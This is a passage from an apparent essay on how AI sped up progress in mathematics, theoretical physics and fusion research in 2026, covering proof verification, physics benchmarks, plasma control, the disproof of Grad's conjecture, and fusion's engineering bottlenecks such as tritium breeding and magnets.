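AI also solved many less famous problems. On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens said he had considered one of these results "complete science fiction".

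Damon Binder, an AI risk researcher at Coefficient Giving, made the broadest count, ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Among the top 300, AI or people working with it resolved 88 in 2026, and people alone resolved seven. Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) gives Binder's estimate that the six months produced about 25 years of progress at the old rate, which would be a 50-fold speed-up. Amodei's compressed century in biology requires only about a tenfold speed-up.

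That figure measures how fast a stock of old problems is shrinking. At the same pace, the other 68 problems in the top 100 would be solved in a little over a year, though they may be harder than the ones AI solved first. Once they were solved, the list could no longer be used to measure progress. Mathematicians would have to judge new work by the questions it raised, which are much harder to count.

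### What one outcome says about a probability

The Navier–Stokes proof is consistent with the 60% forecast, and even with one expert's 30%, since events with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten. It slightly favours the higher forecasts, because an expert who said 81% thought the outcome 2.7 times as likely as an expert who said 30% did.

The date is more informative, because the solution came about a year after the survey began. Suppose an expert who gave a 60% chance of a solution within 15 years thought the chance was the same in each year if nobody had yet succeeded. The chance of a solution in the first year would then be 1 − 0.4^(1/15), or about 6%. The same calculation gives about 10% for the expert who said 81%, and 2% for the one who said 30%. Most experts probably expected AI to improve over the period, which would lower their first-year figures further. So the early solution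 is surprising on almost any reading of the forecasts.

But events given a 6% chance do sometimes happen, and LEAP includes many questions. This one attracts attention because the answer came so early. A fair test of the panel would check, across all closed questions, whether the events it rated at 60% happened about 60% of the time. The proofs that followed in October and November also add less evidence than the same number of independent results would, because models of roughly the same generation produced them all.

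The experts had to predict both how fast AI would improve and how hard the problems would be for it, and they might have been wrong about either. Only the second mistake matters for a forecast of the form "X will come N years after AGI", and we can't distinguish the two mistakes from a single date. A theorem proved earlier than expected is also little evidence of how long a fusion plant would take.

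### Why it went so fast

Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of proving a certain theorem each time it tries. In 500 independent attempts, there is a 99% chance of at least one proof, but somebody still has to find it among the failures, many of which will look convincing. An expert who needs a week to check each attempt could take almost ten years, while a hundred computers that each need an hour per attempt could check all 500 in five hours.

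Checking a proof has to be accurate as well as fast. Suppose only one attempted proof in a thousand is right, and the checker wrongly accepts 1% of the wrong ones. Then about ten of every eleven accepted proofs would be wrong.

Mathematicians can avoid nearly all such errors with Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones. Lean can also make checking much faster. Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture appeared online in 2002 and 2003, several teams spent years going through it, and the Clay Institute awarded the prize in 2010. Alpöge published the Riemann proof in Lean on a Friday, and the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed it the next day. Automatic checking also helps in training, because a computer can mark millions of a model's practice answers.

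Attempts at a proof can also run in parallel. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI had some groups of AI agents try to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others try to prove the opposite. The successful group, which had about 10,000 agents, found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Writing and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. If 10,000 agents had worked for all 88 hours, that would be about a century of agent time.

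Some of the work did have to happen in order. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on an easier problem, in which the fluid has no viscosity. Their success persuaded OpenAI's researchers to move agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and give them the new result. The researchers also had an AI collect the best ideas from each group, which they then passed to the other groups. Each step took hours or days, while a mouse experiment can take months.

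Nobody had to build anything new for the proof, which used existing data centres. The computing cost millions of dollars, according to an AFP report carried by eNCA, *OpenAI says AI solved one of math's hardest problems in days* (2026). Solving less famous problems is far cheaper. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, in *On mass-produced math* (2026), very roughly estimate $100 to $1,000 for each of the 372 October results.

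These prices are misleadingly low if they leave out failed attempts. When OpenAI published ten earlier results at under $2,000 each, Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that it hadn't said how many other problems had cost as much without yielding a solution. In October, OpenAI reported that the 372 results came from about 4,000 problems. It counted 63% of the results, or about 234, as full solutions, so the AI failed to solve about 94% of the problems completely. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, each full solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000, which is still very cheap compared with a mathematician's salary.

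### What a proof checker leaves open

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches the problem mathematicians meant, so a mistake in translation can lead to a valid proof of something else. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the October results. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean team checked the statement as well as the reasoning.

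Someone has to write these formal statements. The website Left to Solve lists 57,410 open problems, invites people to use AI agents to solve them, and uses a proof checker to determine which answers count. Only 1,939 of them, about 3%, already have a statement in Lean. AI can help write more, so this is unlikely to hold mathematics back for long, but someone who understands the problem must still check that the translation is right.

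Understanding the proofs may take much longer. 陳 reports that at the end of November nobody had explained the ideas behind the Riemann proof. Five experts chosen by OpenAI, led by the Nobel Prize-winning physicist David Gross, accepted the proof that Yang–Mills theory exists but admitted they did not fully understand it. The Clay Institute awards a prize only after a solution has been published and mathematicians have accepted it for at least two years, though they can use the theorem in the meantime.

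A theorem may also have no immediate use. Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical implications of the October results. One of them is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a standard tool for analysing signals. It replaces a factor of log n in the running time with (log n)^0.9999999999999. For a billion data points, that reduces the running time by less than one part in a trillion, even if the new method adds no other overhead. Aaronson still expects practical value once people understand the new ideas and apply them elsewhere, and says AI could do this too.

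### Physics problems with a definite answer

Much of theoretical physics is calculation, and AI has improved at this almost as fast as at proofs. In February 2025, Chung, Gao and colleagues tested AI models on 57 new problems in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* and found the research-level ones "mostly unsolved". About a year later, the physicist Suvrat Raju, of the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru, began assembling a harder test.

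*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 50 problems from fields as different as fluid flow and black holes. Raju's team asked experts for the hardest problems they could think of. Each answer had to be known to the expert, easy to check, hard to guess and unpublished. Most contributors adapted a calculation from one of their own recent papers. One problem changed a calculation about a black hole from five dimensions of space and time to four. Raju, who had helped to write the original paper, needed about a day to redo the calculation, while other experts would have needed several.

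Each AI agent received the problem with no hints and normally had up to eight hours. It could write and run programs, and in one version of the test it could also search the web. The agents attempted the full set once in each version, so differences of a few problems may be due to chance.

| AI model | Solved with web search (of 50) | Solved without web search (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
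| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra's answers cost $2.33 each on average. Web search made only a small difference, which suggests that the best models have memorised much of the physics literature.

The scores rose very quickly, but only partly because the models improved. According to *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026), the leading models solved about 60% of the problems in September, when Raju presented preliminary results. On the finished set, Astra at first appeared to solve nearly 90%. Raju's team then showed it the experts' solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, but its response attributed the mistakes to the experts. The experts rechecked their work and found subtle errors, and all of Astra's disputed answers turned out to be right. Correcting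 the answer key raised its score to 98%.

Without a formal checker, even experts' errors can go unnoticed. The test relied on 50 solutions by leading specialists, and several were wrong. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, who had written one of them, now has Astra review one of his old papers a day, and says it has comments on "pretty much every paper". Published physics probably contains many more errors of this kind, and AI could make them easier to find.

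Astra missed only one problem, which was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. No other model solved it either. Chandra and colleagues concede that the answer doesn't quite fit the terms of the question, but they kept the problem because researchers sometimes have to work backwards from imprecise data.

### From calculations to discoveries

None of the 50 problems was important in itself, and Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own. The magnetic-field conjecture for fusion machines that Gemini helped to settle was a well-defined mathematical problem. A physicist must choose a question worth asking and turn it into a calculation. If the calculation is too hard, a good physicist finds an easier one that is still interesting. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, current agents are bad at changing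 direction in this way, and when asked for new problems they focus on details that people find dull.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes a similar distinction about AI research. Agents now make progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, but have more trouble when they must decide which ideas to pursue and when to give up on them. Some of this difficulty is hidden in mathematics because people have spent centuries preparing its list of problems. Physics has fewer questions that could be given to 10,000 agents with a clear test for the answer.

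Calculation was still a large part of the job. One physicist reported in October that Claude had needed ten hours to reproduce the core of his doctoral thesis, which had taken him a year and 500 pages of calculations by hand. Karch keeps AI agents running almost around the clock. Using AI this way should speed up the many projects in which the question is clear and the calculation is long. Kagan-Kans reports an explosion of new papers, though more papers do not necessarily mean faster progress on the largest questions.

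### Quantum gravity

The best-known of these questions is how gravity fits with quantum mechanics. Einstein's general relativity describes gravity and quantum theory describes the other forces, but the most direct way of combining them breaks down at very high energies. String theory and other candidate theories exist, but their distinctive effects should generally become strong only at energies about 10^15 times higher than the largest particle accelerator reaches, so physicists cannot simply run an experiment to choose between them.

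A proof checker such as Lean can't determine which theory is true either. It could confirm that a theory's predictions follow from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe the universe. Physicists can still rule out a theory without an experiment, for instance if its probabilities don't add up to one or if it doesn't reproduce general relativity at everyday energies. AI could run such tests on far more candidates than people ever have. But several might pass, and string theory has passed many consistency tests without convincing all physicists that it is true.

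Astra solved all 11 TheoPhysEval problems on gravity, cosmology and holography, an approach that relates gravity to a quantum theory with one fewer dimension. Juan Maldacena, who founded that approach, told Kagan-Kans that he uses AI for some calculations and to search the literature. Chandra and colleagues think that such tools might lead to breakthroughs on longstanding problems, and that AI able to do excellent research alone might arrive soon. But they say nobody can currently hand an agent a major physics problem and expect a solution. Kagan-Kans talked to Raju, Maldacena, Karch and others, and finds the biggest questions so open that it is unclear how quickly AI can help.

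AGI would by definition be able to choose good questions, but it would still lack the measurements unless it thought of a cheaper experiment. For example, physicists have proposed tabletop tests of whether gravity can entangle two tiny objects. A positive result would be strong evidence that gravity is quantum, but would probably not show which theory of quantum gravity is right.

The lag for quantum gravity therefore depends heavily on the milestone. A consistent theory that most experts find convincing could come within a few years of AGI, or even before it, if the main obstacle is a missing idea. Experimental confirmation could take decades longer, and might never come if all the surviving theories predict the same result for every feasible experiment.

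## AI in fusion physics: control, simulation and design

Physicists already know the laws that govern nuclear fusion, which makes it an easier problem than quantum gravity in one respect. They could in principle calculate how any fusion machine would behave, but the calculations are enormous, and few machines exist on which to check them. AI is already speeding up some of the calculations. How much sooner this brings fusion power depends partly on how many of the open questions physicists can answer by calculation.

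### How fusion works

Most fusion projects plan to use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. When a deuterium nucleus and a tritium nucleus collide hard enough, they fuse into a helium nucleus and release a fast neutron. The nuclei repel each other electrically, so the fuel usually has to be hotter than 100 million degrees Celsius. At such temperatures, electrons separate from their nuclei and the gas becomes a plasma. The Joint European Torus (JET), which ran in Oxfordshire for 40 years until 2023, passed 150 million degrees and was at times the hottest point in the solar system, as Griffin, Wallace and Brown (2026) note in *Science Needs AI Data Stocktakes*.

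No material can hold a plasma this hot. In laser fusion, a powerful pulse compresses a tiny pellet of fuel so quickly that some of it fuses before the pellet flies apart. In magnetic fusion, charged particles spiral tightly around magnetic field lines. If the lines run round inside a doughnut-shaped chamber, most of the particles stay off the walls. The lines also have to twist as they go round, because particles in a plain circular field slowly drift out.

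A tokamak, the most common design, gets most of this twist from a large electric current in the plasma. The tokamak's shape is the same all the way round, but the current can suddenly collapse. A stellarator gets the twist from oddly shaped magnets outside the plasma. It needs no large plasma current and can run steadily, but its three-dimensional shape is difficult to design and build.

Physicists measure progress with the fusion gain Q, the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to heat the fuel. At Q = 1 the two are equal, but a power plant needs a much higher Q. Suppose a plant delivers 50 megawatts of heating to its plasma with equipment that is 40% efficient, so the equipment draws 125 megawatts of electricity, and the plant converts 40% of its total heat output into electricity.

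| Q | Fusion power (megawatts) | Share of plasma heating that comes from fusion | Electricity left over (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 17% | −85 |
| 5 | 250 | 50% | −5 |
| 10 | 500 | 67% | 95 |
| 25 | 1,250 | 83% | 395 |

Magnets, pumps and refrigeration would use some of what is left. The third column matters more for the physics. The helium nucleus, also called an alpha particle, carries about a fifth of the energy from each reaction. Because it is electrically charged, the magnetic field holds it in and it heats the plasma, while the neutron escapes. Fusion therefore supplies a share Q / (Q + 5) of the heating, which is more than half only when Q is above 5.

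JET reached its best Q, about 0.67, in 1997. The National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, passed a Q of 1 in December 2022, when 2.05 megajoules of laser light released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid to produce that light.

### Learning to steer a plasma

A tokamak's control system has to adjust the magnets thousands of times a second to keep the plasma in place. Engineers traditionally design separate controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape. In 2022 Jonas Degrave, Federico Felici and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne replaced these with a single neural network. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to raise a score. The training took place entirely in a simulator, where the network scored points for keeping the plasma close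 to a requested shape. The researchers then connected it to TCV, the centre's tokamak, without further training.

The network read 92 measurements and set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils, 10,000 times a second. It produced several quite different plasma shapes, and for 0.2 seconds it kept two separate plasmas in the chamber at once.

TCV can hold a plasma for up to about three seconds and then needs around 15 minutes to cool down, so an eight-hour day allows only about 30 attempts. The network could fail as often as necessary in the simulator. Training in the simulator worked because a plasma's shape depends mostly on magnetism, which the simulator represented well. Turbulence, which carries heat out of the plasma, is much harder to simulate, and a controller can't learn to handle an effect that its simulator leaves out.

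DeepMind has since begun work on a more powerful machine, SPARC, a compact tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) is building in Massachusetts (Google DeepMind, 2025). A small machine that produces a lot of fusion power has to shed a lot of heat through a small area of wall. In the first phase of the collaboration, the partners are studying whether reinforcement learning can spread this heat by moving the plasma. AI might also retune ordinary control programs for each pulse (a single run of the machine). Google is optimistic about the project, but it has a financial interest in it as an investor in CFS. Nobody can test the controllers on a real SPARC plasma until the machine runs.

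### Predicting disruptions

When the current in a tokamak collapses, the plasma dumps its energy into the machine within thousandths of a second. Physicists call this a disruption, and Griffin and colleagues count it among the biggest obstacles to a power plant. AI models can already predict with high accuracy the disruptions in records of past experiments. Predicting future disruptions on more powerful machines, early enough to stop them, is still an open problem.

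High accuracy may also not be enough for a model that predicts disruptions. Suppose that 5% of pulses end in a disruption, and that a model catches 95% of these but raises a false alarm in 5% of the healthy pulses. Half of its alarms would then be false. If a power plant shut down at every alarm to avoid damage, half of its shutdowns would be unnecessary.

It would be better to prevent disruptions without ending the pulse. In 2024 Jaemin Seo, Egemen Kolemen and colleagues tried this on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. They focused on the tearing instability, in which the magnetic surfaces inside the plasma break and reconnect, often shortly before a disruption. They trained one neural network on earlier DIII-D pulses to estimate the risk of tearing up to 300 milliseconds ahead. A second network adjusted the heating beams and the plasma's shape to keep the pressure high and the risk below a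 set limit, and it succeeded in a few test pulses.

Both networks depended on data from DIII-D's past experiments. A much more powerful tokamak would have no such data on its first day, and its operators could hardly let it disrupt hundreds of times to collect some. Griffin and colleagues therefore propose a competition to predict disruptions in new experiments, possibly with pulses set aside for difficult cases. The competition could test whether a model works on several reactors, works with damaged sensors and gives enough warning for someone to act. Researchers are already training models to infer one sensor's reading from the others, which would help if radiation destroyed some of a reactor's instruments.

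### Faster simulations

A detailed plasma simulation can take weeks on a large supercomputer, and many months for scientists who don't have one. It has to represent both the tiny, rapid movements of electrons and slow changes in the whole plasma. To save time, researchers can run the simulation many times with different inputs and train a neural network, called a surrogate, to predict its outputs.

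In 2020, Karel van de Plassche, Jonathan Citrin and colleagues described a neural network trained on 300 million results from a simplified model of plasma turbulence. They used it to simulate three pulses of the JET tokamak, which cut the calculation time from hours to tens of seconds. The final temperatures and densities differed from the original model's by roughly 1% to 15%.

That is the error relative to the slower model, and the error relative to a real plasma could be larger. A surrogate inherits the errors of the program it was trained on, and it becomes unreliable when conditions differ much from those in its training data. Griffin and colleagues want surrogates for programs that are more accurate but need more computation. They also want more simulators like DeepMind's TORAX, which can combine surrogates for different parts of the plasma. Most physicists run a simulation to answer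 one narrow question, so large sets of training runs rarely exist. Many of the programs are finicky, and choosing their settings takes experience. AI agents could probably take over much of this work soon, since it is mostly writing, running and checking software.

Physicists also used calculations to make progress on two old questions in 2026. They have known since 1982 that a plasma with enough heating suddenly switches to a state that holds heat much better, but they struggled to predict how much heating this takes. Lee (2026), in *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma*, reports that physicists in Lausanne now have a model that can predict it, which should help designers decide how much heating equipment a reactor needs. The other question was how alpha particles affect the turbulence that drains heat from a reactor's core. Camp (2026), in *The power plant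 players unlocking the grid*, reports that new simulations suggest the particles reduce this turbulence. If so, a self-heating plasma should hold its heat better than physicists had feared.

### Grad's conjecture

To design a stellarator, engineers search through possible shapes. For each one, a program looks for an equilibrium, in which the magnetic force balances the pressure of the plasma everywhere:

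(∇ × B) × B = ∇p

Here B is the magnetic field and p is the pressure. Other programs then estimate how well the shape would hold particles and whether anyone could build magnets for it. In 2025 the German company Proxima Fusion released more than 150,000 computed shapes, partly so that people could train AI to help with the search.

In a good equilibrium, the pressure is highest along a closed curve in the middle of the doughnut, called the magnetic axis, and falls smoothly outward across the nested surfaces around it. In 1967 the mathematician Harold Grad conjectured that such equilibria do not exist in general unless the plasma has a symmetry, such as being the same all the way round. An ideal tokamak has that symmetry, but a stellarator doesn't. If Grad was right, stellarator designers were trying to approximate a perfect equilibrium that did not exist.

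A more precise version from 2021, quoted in *An Analytic Toroidal MHD Equilibrium with Trivial Euclidean Symmetry Group* (2026), allows three kinds of symmetry: reflection in a plane, rotation about an axis, and a helical pattern. It covers only equilibria with others close to them, so an isolated solution would not refute it.

Grad's reasoning concerned surfaces on which each field line closes on itself, returning to its starting point after a few circuits. A pressure gradient on such a surface would require an infinite current unless the sum of dℓ/|B|, over small steps dℓ along the line, is the same for every line on the surface. If the twist of the field varies from surface to surface, surfaces with closed lines lie arbitrarily close together. The pressure would then seemingly have to flatten in so many places that it could not fall smoothly.

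The first disproof, *Counterexamples to Grad's conjecture* by Gómez-Serrano, Liehr and Taylor (2026), came on 21 September 2026, according to a chronology in *Gemini 4協助擴展核融合磁場解，讓模擬程式多了驗算基準* by 林 (2026). The three mathematicians had written a detailed plan in July and then used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to fill in technical details and write a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Their solutions are unlike the field in a real stellarator because the field lines go round the doughnut only the short way and the field disappears on the magnetic axis.

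A day later, Landreman (2026), a physicist at the University of Maryland, submitted the first explicit formulas in *Analytic toroidal 3D MHD equilibria and steady Euler flows with invariant surfaces*. He had found them with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro. One family of solutions comes from a surprisingly simple trick. It starts from a known symmetric equilibrium B₀ with the property

(B₀ · ∇)B₀ = −(x, y, 4z)

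A point that travels along a field line at the speed B₀ then moves like a weight on springs, swinging twice vertically for each horizontal swing. Stretching the field by one factor in the x direction and another in the y direction changes the size of the swings but not their timing, so the equation above still holds. This guarantees that some smooth pressure balances the new field. In one of Landreman's examples, the doughnut is 22% larger in one direction and 29% smaller in the other, so it no longer looks the same all the way round.

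In early October a team from Google DeepMind and Maryland, which included Landreman, gave a small group of Gemini 4 agents his paper and its list of open questions. Issan, Citrin and colleagues (2026) report in *Analytic non-axisymmetric 3D MHD equilibria without stellarator symmetry* that promising candidates appeared within hours. The new formulas add an adjustable number to each of Landreman's two families of solutions, which removes their symmetry under a half-turn about a horizontal axis. The researchers chose the problem, steered the agents and rederived every result independently.

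Gómez-Serrano's group and Landreman disproved the conjecture with help from models made by companies other than Google. Gemini extended the result two weeks later, so one headline on Udinmwen's article, that Gemini shattered the conjecture in a few hours, is wrong.

Landreman's September paper listed five directions for further work, and within seven weeks researchers had published solutions in at least three of them. *Counterexamples to Grad's conjecture of any knot type* (2026) constructs equilibria in doughnuts tied into any kind of knot. In November the team from DeepMind and Maryland used Gemini again for *Non-axisymmetric MHD equilibria with an arbitrary number of field periods* (Issan, José and colleagues, 2026), which gives formulas for plasmas made of any number of repeating segments. Earlier formulas covered at most two segments, but most real stellarators have at least three, and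 Germany's Wendelstein 7-X has five.

### What the disproof changes for a reactor

The most practical benefit is a better way to test software. Programs that compute stellarator equilibria give approximate answers, and until September nobody had explicit formulas for a realistic twisted field to compare them with. An engineer can now give a program the outer surface of an exact solution and check whether it finds the right field inside. Gemini's October formulas extend these tests to shapes that lack the half-turn symmetry that normally halves the number of unknowns a program must find.

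Landreman also finds it reassuring to know for certain that strongly asymmetric equilibria with perfect surfaces exist. But the designers of Wendelstein 7-X, which has operated since 2015, didn't wait for proof and relied on approximate equilibria.

None of the new solutions is a reactor design. An equilibrium can be unstable, and Issan and colleagues prove that all three of their November families are. A reactor would need a stable equilibrium that also confines fast particles long enough to heat the plasma, with a field that buildable magnets can produce. Landreman's list includes the question of whether an exact equilibrium can be quasisymmetric, meaning that its field strength follows a hidden regular pattern that stops particles from drifting out. Answering that would matter more to a designer than most of the results so far. The disproof of Grad's conjecture probably brings fusion power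 forward very little, because no reactor project was waiting for it.

### Few machines and scattered data

Fusion has no equivalent of the large public database of protein structures that AlphaFold learned from. Griffin and colleagues interviewed 25 experts to find out what data exist for magnetic fusion and what prevents AI from using them. (Google DeepMind published the essay, and its own fusion team would benefit from more open data.)

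Most researchers run their experiments at only about ten leading facilities. These facilities record plenty of raw measurements, but someone has to correct for noise and mark events such as the start of a disruption before AI can learn much from the data. The well-checked datasets may contain only a few hundred or a few thousand pulses. Many of those pulses are similar, because experiments are expensive and physicists tend to choose settings they expect to work.

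Other data are difficult to obtain or combine. Most of JET's measurements are still raw, and releasing them may require the agreement of all its original European partners. One expert called the data a "stranded asset". In Britain, the public body that funded the MAST tokamak has strong rules on open data, but the body that funds its successor, MAST-U, does not have the same rules. Laboratories define and store the same quantities in different ways. The explanation for a strange reading may exist only in a scientist's logbook, and a model without access to it could mistake an instrument fault for new physics.

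AGI could quickly remove some of these obstacles by reading the logbooks, marking the disruptions and converting the data to a common format, work that fusion laboratories now lack the engineers to do. But it could not consent to the data's release on behalf of JET's partners. Griffin and colleagues suggest releasing at least 30% of JET's experimental data by 2028, and expect the negotiations to be much harder than deciding what to release.

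Even complete access to old data would leave the largest gap, because no magnetic fusion machine has yet produced a plasma that gets most of its heat from its own fusion. At JET's best Q of 0.67, fusion supplied about 12% of the heating. The National Ignition Facility has produced plasmas that mainly heat themselves, but they last less than a billionth of a second and are smaller than a pinhead, so researchers can learn little from them about turbulence or control in a tokamak.

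### Which questions need a new machine

Some of the open questions are purely mathematical, like the one about exact quasisymmetry, and AI could answer them as it answered Grad's. Calculating whether a proposed stellarator would hold its fast particles is a long but well-defined task, and physicists can check the method on existing stellarators. AI could probably also settle many questions about turbulence under conditions that today's machines can reach. When a simulation and an experiment disagree, physicists often can't tell whether the theory, the program or the measurement is wrong. An AI that compared thousands of old pulses with accurate simulations might find out which.

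Calculations can predict how a self-heated plasma will behave, but nobody can check those predictions yet. Alpha particles heat the plasma, which changes its pressure, and the pressure affects the turbulence. The turbulence then determines how much heat stays in, and so how much fusion follows. In existing tokamaks, most of the heat comes from equipment that operators can turn down, so they have never had to control this loop at full strength. The simulations in which alpha particles calm the turbulence cover one part of the loop.

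A superintelligence with enough computing power might simulate the whole loop accurately and get the design right the first time. This is more plausible for fusion than for quantum gravity, because the physical laws governing fusion are known. But a plasma's behaviour also depends on details that designers know only roughly in advance, such as the condition of the chamber walls and the impurities that come off them. Even so, a very good simulation might cut the time needed to adjust the first powerful machine from years to months.

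Only experiments on a powerful tokamak can show whether a controller avoids disruptions month after month, or spreads the heat well enough to protect real walls. If it reaches a Q well above 5, the same machine would also provide the first measurements of a tokamak plasma that mostly heats itself. AI could choose the most informative pulses and analyse each one before the next begins, but only once the machine is built.

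## From a demonstration machine to fusion power on the grid

CFS is building SPARC, a tokamak in Massachusetts, to show that a compact machine can release more fusion energy than it takes to heat the plasma. SPARC will not generate electricity, but ARC, a 400-megawatt power plant that CFS plans to build near Richmond, Virginia, would. ARC needs a supply of fuel, walls that can withstand fusion neutrons, powerful magnets, permits and a grid connection. AI can help with all of these, but a lack of ideas is only one reason they are slow.

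CFS expects ARC to deliver power in the early 2030s, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). Helion Energy, another American company, says it will supply electricity to Microsoft by 2028, though TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) is sceptical of such promises. Type One Energy, which is developing a stellarator in Tennessee, expects a 400-megawatt plant to be fully running by 2034.

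Academic forecasts are later. *Lithium enrichment threatens to curb fusion deployment* (Ward, Pearson and colleagues, 2026) supposes that about ten commercial plants could operate before 2050. *Fusion* (Lopes Cardozo, Lange and Kramer, 2015) puts the first ten in the early 2060s. Companies have a reason to be optimistic because they depend on investors. CFS alone has raised about $4 billion. *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round* (Trabish, 2026) reports that experts still disagree about how soon fusion could become commercial.

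### Getting SPARC above Q = 1

According to Fusion Energy Base, SPARC was about 80% complete in August 2026, and CFS expected to finish construction in early to mid 2027. The operators will begin with a low-power test called first plasma and then raise the power from pulse to pulse. *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) describes two ways to exceed a Q of 1. The operators could run the magnets at full strength with the plasma in its ordinary state, or use a weaker field and put the plasma into the state that holds heat better. CFS designed SPARC for a Q above 10, so the machine could fall well short of that and still exceed 1.

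The length of this step depends on how many pulses the operators need and how often something breaks. The schedule can slip badly, as it did at the National Ignition Facility, which was finished in 2009 but took more than 13 years to pass a Q of 1. AI could plan SPARC's pulses and work out within minutes why one failed, but technicians would still have to warm up the magnets and open the machine to replace a damaged part.

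SPARC's pulses should last about ten seconds. A power plant has to run for months, so even a complete success would leave several problems for ARC.

### Breeding tritium

One of these problems is the supply of tritium fuel, which hardly exists in nature because half of any amount decays every 12 years. A plant that produces 400 megawatts of electricity needs roughly 1,000 megawatts of fusion power and would burn about 56 kilograms of tritium in a year of continuous running. The world's civil stock, most of which comes from heavy-water fission reactors, is only a few tens of kilograms.

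A fusion plant therefore has to make its own tritium in a blanket, a layer of material containing lithium that surrounds the plasma. When a neutron from the plasma hits a lithium nucleus, the nucleus can split into helium and tritium. Each fusion reaction uses up one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, so the blanket would replace exactly what the plasma burns if every neutron produced one tritium nucleus. But some neutrons hit something else, and some tritium gets lost. Ward and colleagues say a blanket must breed about 20% more tritium than the plasma burns. Designers get the extra neutrons by adding beryllium or lead, whose nuclei can release two neutrons when a fast one hits them.

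Nobody has run a complete breeding blanket on a fusion machine, and SPARC won't have one. In July 2026 CFS joined LIBRTI, a British research programme on tritium breeding, according to Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *CFS named first international partner in UKAEA's LIBRTI programme* (2026). Researchers can put a small piece of blanket in front of a neutron source and measure how much tritium it produces. But a whole blanket also has gaps for pipes and heating equipment, so ARC may be the first test of a complete blanket.

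The blanket also needs lithium enriched in lithium-6, the isotope that captures slow neutrons easily. Natural lithium contains only about 7.5% lithium-6, while most designs require 60% to 90%. Ward and colleagues estimate that a plant about the size of ARC needs 100 tonnes of lithium-6, including enough for a spare blanket, even though it consumes only about a thousandth of that each year.

The only process that has enriched lithium on a large scale uses mercury. Between 1953 and 1963, the American weapons plant at Oak Ridge used 11,000 tonnes of mercury to make about 100 tonnes of lithium-6, enough for one power plant. About a tenth of the mercury escaped, and the United States later banned the process. Lithium-6 now costs about $50,000 a kilogram in small quantities. At that price, 100 tonnes would cost $5 billion, more than CFS has raised in total.

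This obstacle is partly a lack of ideas, so it is a good target for AI. Chemists have tried to separate lithium isotopes with lasers, ring-shaped molecules called crown ethers, and algae, and the UK Atomic Energy Authority is paying six companies to develop better methods. A better blanket design might also work with natural lithium, which would remove the need for enrichment. If no such blanket works, someone will have to build an enrichment plant and run it for years.

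### Testing materials under fusion neutrons

The neutrons that breed tritium also damage the materials they pass through. They knock atoms out of place and produce helium inside metal, which can make steel swell or turn brittle. Fission reactors can reproduce some of this damage, but their neutrons have less energy and create less helium in most steels. EnkiAI's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Tokamak Supply Chain* lists wall materials that can withstand years of heat and neutrons among the problems CFS still has to solve for ARC.

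No existing laboratory can expose materials to enough neutrons of the right energy to reproduce the damage from years in a fusion power plant. A European-led project is building a neutron source for this purpose near Granada in Spain, but it probably won't start testing before the 2030s. Reproducing five years of damage will then take five years if the neutrons are as intense as in a power plant. A source twice as intense would take half as long, although metal doesn't always respond to fast damage as it does to slow damage. Ten sources would let researchers test ten times as many alloys, but each test would take just as long.

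AI could predict which alloys are likely to last, so researchers would need to test fewer of them. CFS could also start ARC without long-term data and replace the inner parts often. That would be enough to deliver electricity for the first time, but a plant that keeps shutting down to replace parts would struggle to make a profit.

### Making the magnets

CFS winds its magnets from tape coated with a thin layer of superconductor, which carries large currents without resistance even in a very strong field. The stronger field allows SPARC to be compact. Early reviewers doubted that the company could build such magnets, but a large prototype worked in 2021. Shankland reports that by late August 2026, CFS had tested 13 of the main magnets and found them nearly identical. SPARC needs 18, each weighing 20 tons, according to OODA Loop's *Commonwealth Fusion installs first of 18 magnets in SPARC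 reactor*.

How long it takes to make the magnets depends mostly on how many machines are coating tape and winding coils, so more money can shorten it. Nuclear News' *From SPARC to ARC* (2026) notes that CFS already has a factory and has agreed to supply magnets to another fusion company, Realta. CFS would still need to retool its production lines and make many more magnets for ARC.

### Permits and the grid

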